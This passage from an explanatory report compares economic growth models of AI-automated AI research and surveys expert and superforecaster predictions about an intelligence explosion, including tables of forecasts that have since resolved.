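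Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time gain in coordination, because automated researchers can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. Their similarity is currently also a weakness. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

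Trammell proposes a test in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work for a fixed period on the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up nanoGPT, a small program for training a language model. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then check how far better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period matters because ideas would also get harder to find in a longer project, making it difficult to separate the two causes of slower progress.

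The test would be cheap by the standards of AI companies, and it would measure something that is only an assumption in today's growth models. But a nanoGPT experiment takes minutes, so the result would be a poor guide to research that depends on three-month training runs. Progress could also level off because the remaining improvements are too hard for any of the agents.

### Improvements out of the agents' reach

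Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this possibility with their robot that can reach only the lower apples on a tree. Let q be the share of apples within the robot's reach. People find unpicked apples at rate r_H per dollar and agents at rate r_A, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on each. The share of apples left on the tree is

q e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−q) e^(−r_H x_H)

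Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so spending more on them never removes the apples at the top. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them at a tenth of what it costs people. Suppose also that people working alone would find 63% of all the apples for $1 million.

| Total spending | Left by people alone | Left by agents alone | Left by the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
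| $0.2 million | 82% | 48% | 48% |
| $1 million | 37% | 40% | 21% |
| $2 million | 14% | 40% | 8% |

In the best mix, the first $260,000 goes to agents and everything after that goes to people. The agents save a great deal of money, but once people take over again, each further million dollars removes 63% of what is left, the same as without agents. A new generation of agents therefore brings a one-time jump but no lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to look like smooth progress in practice, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents new things to improve.

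Records of attempts to speed up nanoGPT training fit this pattern. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contributors to a public competition cut the time needed to train a model to a fixed standard from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. The largest human contributions included a new training algorithm, Muon, which saved 21% and was later adopted by several AI companies. Two typical contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each, for example by replacing slow loops with faster library calls. Cunningham and colleagues also report a METR test on nanoGPT in which the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, but its returns fell much more slowly than the agents' as spending rose.

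This evidence dates from the first half of 2026 and may already understate what agents can discover. The 3-SAT algorithm that Claude found in October, for example, was a difficult discovery. It is less clear whether agents can now make equally deep discoveries about how to train models, because a proof is easier to check than a claim that a method will work at large scale.

The model can still produce an explosion if the robots grow by eating the apples. Suppose each extra centimetre of reach exposes 0.6% of the apples, and each 1% eaten makes the next robot two centimetres taller. One centimetre of growth then leads to 1.2 centimetres in the next generation, and growth accelerates. If a centimetre exposes only 0.4% of the apples, it leads to 0.8 centimetres, and growth fades. The outcome depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' reach.

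Cunningham and Shetty guess that there are many in areas where experiments are quick, such as the instructions and software around a finished model, and fewer in the initial training of large models. They leave out the shortage of compute for experiments. Tadepalli adds that they treat AI labour as abundant, so efficiency plays no part in their model.

### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into links, without modelling how research works inside. They measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability makes algorithms improve 0.8% faster. The strength of this loop is the product, 0.4. Better algorithms also directly affect how easy the next improvement is to find. If the elasticity of this second loop is 0.7,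 the two loops add up to 1.1. When the total is above 1, progress accelerates even if human labour and compute don't grow.

For their calibration, they rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5, because a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives their threshold of about 15% more research effort per point.

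The estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, comes from two models' scores and a staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear speedup. Anthropic's staff later said AI let them produce four times as much, though they were describing a different model, Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

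The 9% figure may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because total research effort rises by less than researchers' productivity, since experiments need chips as well as people. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain was 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

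The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and even the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research effort is probably growing faster than that now, since companies run far more AI agents than they did in 2024. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

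Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the gain. Data from 2023 imply that one more point on the index is equivalent to running 16 to 35% more copies of the AI system. If companies spend their research budgets well, the effect on total research effort is that gain multiplied by the share of the budget that goes to running AI researchers. With a 35% gain, that share would have to be about half to reach the threshold, and with a 16% gain even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. By this estimate, the loop is further from self-sustaining acceleration than the survey suggests, though the estimate relies on older data.

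The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Total compute can then fall by at most half, so progress comes in a "growth spurt" that ends. Or AI might become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as fast at messier work. Progress would then accelerate inside AI companies, but this would be hard to notice in most of the economy.

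Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the finding that many past algorithmic gains depended on ever larger training runs. They argue that companies may have found such algorithms because they were expanding their compute and had no reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

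### Software, chips and the wider economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows hardware to improve and adds two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software. And when AI raises economic output, companies can spend more on research and computers. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

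*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* presents the same authors' main results for a wider audience. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, a 13% share would be enough for explosive growth, and an 8% share would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating one in ordinary production. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

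These low thresholds depend on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is exactly 1, which rules out bottlenecks because extra AI work always raises the total by the same percentage. If labour is a field's only input and AI does 13% of the tasks, every tenfold increase in AI work raises output by 35%, without limit. In Tadepalli's formula with σ at 0.5, output could never rise by more than 32% in total. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important, but find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, which is also the point of Tadepalli's condition on capability.

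The economic part of the feedback seems weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But AI companies can already buy more chips with money from sales and investors, without waiting for the whole economy to grow. Davidson and colleagues write that an explosion could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough to cause one.

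### The models compared

| Model | Held fixed | What can stop the loop | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Compute and human researchers | Slow growth in efficiency or in the share of tasks AI can do | Acceleration in 49% of simulated draws |
| Trammell | Hardware, in the simplest case | Slow improvement in tools for parallel work | r above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion |
| Cunningham and Shetty | The stock of possible improvements | Too few improvements just beyond the agents' reach | One-time jumps, unless reachable improvements are dense enough |
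| Cunningham and colleagues | Human labour and compute, in the calibration | Any link in the loop that weakens | A little over half the necessary strength, and rising |
| Davidson and colleagues | The share of tasks AI does in each sector | Ideas getting harder to find, or bottlenecks if automation is slow | Explosive growth at 13% automation if there are no bottlenecks |

Several of these limits can apply at once. Adding Trammell's limit or a shortage of experiments to Tadepalli's model could only lower his 49%, because either would be another obstacle to research. Growth in hardware would raise the figure, but new factories take years to build, so chips are more likely to sustain a slow acceleration than to cause a burst lasting months. Better research judgement could raise it much sooner, since a system that picks better experiments needs fewer chips and fewer colleagues to make the same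 progress. None of the five models measures how quickly AI is acquiring that skill.

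## Expert surveys and forecasts

Experts can weigh evidence that doesn't fit into one equation, so they can form opinions on questions that the growth models leave open. The results depend heavily on which experts answer and how the question is worded.

### AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts ran the largest survey to ask directly about an intelligence explosion. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that respondents read an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then rated how likely it was to be "broadly correct". The median answer was an even chance, which the survey defined as 41 to 60%.

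*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of respondents thought an explosion was at least 50% likely. Respondents didn't quite say this, because the even-chance option starts at 41% and they were judging an argument that assumes AI already does nearly all research. Someone who thinks AI will never do that much research could still call the argument correct.

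Other questions were about what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. These medians had barely changed since 2016, although the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

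The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of AI that can do every task 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A separate group, asked about the automation of all occupations, put a 50% chance at 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of such AI, so many were probably working out an answer on the spot.

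### Forecasters and interviewees in 2025

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked eight experts with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting general events, to estimate the chance that AI would improve as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured improvement in effective compute, meaning how much more compute a developer would have needed to match the newer models with the older algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

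A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by January 2027, although a very fast 2028 could make up for a slower 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is less than a threefold speedup, but it makes 8% look low.

Participants also said what would change their forecasts. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Neither group would change its forecasts much if AI beat people at the day-long problems of RE-Bench, because many participants already expected that by 2027. With so few participants, one or two people could have shifted any of these medians.

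Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit.

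Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said that people there had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that colleagues might call anyone who raised the subject a crackpot. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, so agreement inside a company partly reflects who joins it.

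### One panel says 2050, another 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates than the companies do. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) predicted when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, the system must outperform the professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, be commercially available, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

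Both groups put the chance that it will happen this century at 80%. The median expert also gave a 75% chance that it will happen by 2065 if it happens at all. For someone with exactly those views, the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, reports surveys from that August in which 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

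The gap between 2030 and 2050 is probably due mostly to differences between the questions. An AI system could make one great discovery and still be worse than a good professional in many occupations, and just one such occupation is enough to fail the panel's definition. The same person could therefore give both answers consistently. AI also improved between the two polls, but the panel's opinions change slowly. Over the nine months to May 2026, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10.

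Anthropic's staff and the public answered in the same month, and neither wording nor timing can explain the gap between them. They largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about how much it would improve. Staff can use models that the company hasn't released, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they chose to work there and have an interest in the company's success, and a poll can't separate inside knowledge from wishful thinking.

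The LEAP question is also harder to interpret because panellists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such AI exists. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* recounts that the institute had to correct an earlier report that misread a question of this type. If everyone expects a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid, then everyone expects the majority to say it wasn't rapid, which is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance.

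The medians also do not show how much experts differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### AI 2027 and Jack Clark's forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, considered 2027 the single most likely year. His median, the year by which he thought an explosion as likely as not, was already 2028, and some of his co-authors had medians in the early 2030s. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, newspapers later compared the authors' old most likely years with their new medians, which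 made the change in their views look larger than it was.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. A few months later, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These forecasts moved by years and back again within 19 months, so they aren't accurate to the nearest year.

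These forecasts are based on models, but many of their inputs are judgements. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how much AI would speed up research at each of several milestones, then uses a simulation to fill in the pace between them. If the estimated speedups are too high, the simulated pace will be too fast.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that AI research will happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. He used no formal model and writes that public information brought him to this view "reluctantly". He means a system so powerful that "it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Apolo, a software company, quotes the passage on its blog. Clark's forecast covers full automation but not an explosion, since progress could still slow down afterwards. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub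 Pachocki, also expects a fully automated research system by 2028. Pachocki leads the work meant to produce that system, so his forecast is partly a plan.

### The September 2026 paper as a statement of opinion

The paper by Chan and colleagues contains calculations, but it attracted attention mainly because of its 22 authors, who include Clark, Pachocki, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers.

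The authors agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also agree that this could set off an intelligence explosion and that governments should prepare before anyone knows whether it will, but they do not predict one. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first writes that, according to the paper, self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later correctly reports that its authors consider one far from certain.

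They leave open whether useful experiments will need ever more compute, which tasks will resist automation, and how much long training runs will slow progress. They also say that after 2028 there will probably be too little new internet text to sustain even today's pace of progress. They don't know how widely the alternative, training models on problems with checkable answers, will work. They add that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general.

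A paper like this can't show how common its authors' view is, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely such scenarios were. The paper also isn't independent of the other evidence. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, two of its authors, also built some of the growth models, and much of its evidence on automation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper is valuable because it shows that people from rival companies and from universities accept the same account of what is known and unknown.

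### Forecasts that have come due

The oldest forecasts of an intelligence explosion were much too early, and some recent ones were too early as well. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, a deadline now about a year away.

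Forecasts in single fields have more often underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared International Mathematical Olympiad results with predictions from its 2022 tournament. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters considered whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Murphy and colleagues give the median expert's probability for 2040, and Bazir gives it for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a test of very hard programming problems.

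| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | 1965 | Didn't happen |
| Yudkowsky: explosion in 2021 | 1996 | Didn't happen |
| Musk: AI more intelligent than any person by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Didn't happen |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem: experts 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | August to September 2025 | Happened in September 2026 |
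| Best score on hard programming problems: experts 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | November to December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task done with 80% success by the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours | April to May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

One surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a small chance. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they aren't independent, because the same burst of progress caused them all. Some are also smaller than they look. The programming test, for example, had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

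The recent misses are mostly in fields where a computer can check the answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. They expected the mathematics in the 2040s or early 2050s, but AI was doing it by 2026. These misses don't mean that every forecast should be earlier. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 in its newer surveys.

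People who expected fast progress have a better recent record. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 in a survey meant to track something like the AI 2027 worldview. The median participant expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* finds that the group's combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public interest in AI. This counts in their favour, but predicting benchmark scores one year ahead is much easier than predicting when AI will surpass people at everything.

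### Where forecasts share their evidence

Many of these forecasts draw on METR's time horizons. The original AI Futures Model used them to estimate when AI would automate coding, according to a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project that adds other evidence. Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also named time horizons as a sign to watch, and one guessed that a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away. The best models' horizons have since grown from about two hours to 27, which is between three and four doublings. But if time horizons exaggerate progress on real research, all of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the measurements.

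Expert opinion is more useful where measurements are scarce. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical. These opinions come from people who do research, and they agree with METR's later finding that models were weak at designing new evaluations.

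Experts are less reliable about which milestone would be decisive evidence of an intelligence explosion. One interviewee suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the productivity gain at Anthropic in 2026 is already about tenfold, but people there still make most of the research decisions.
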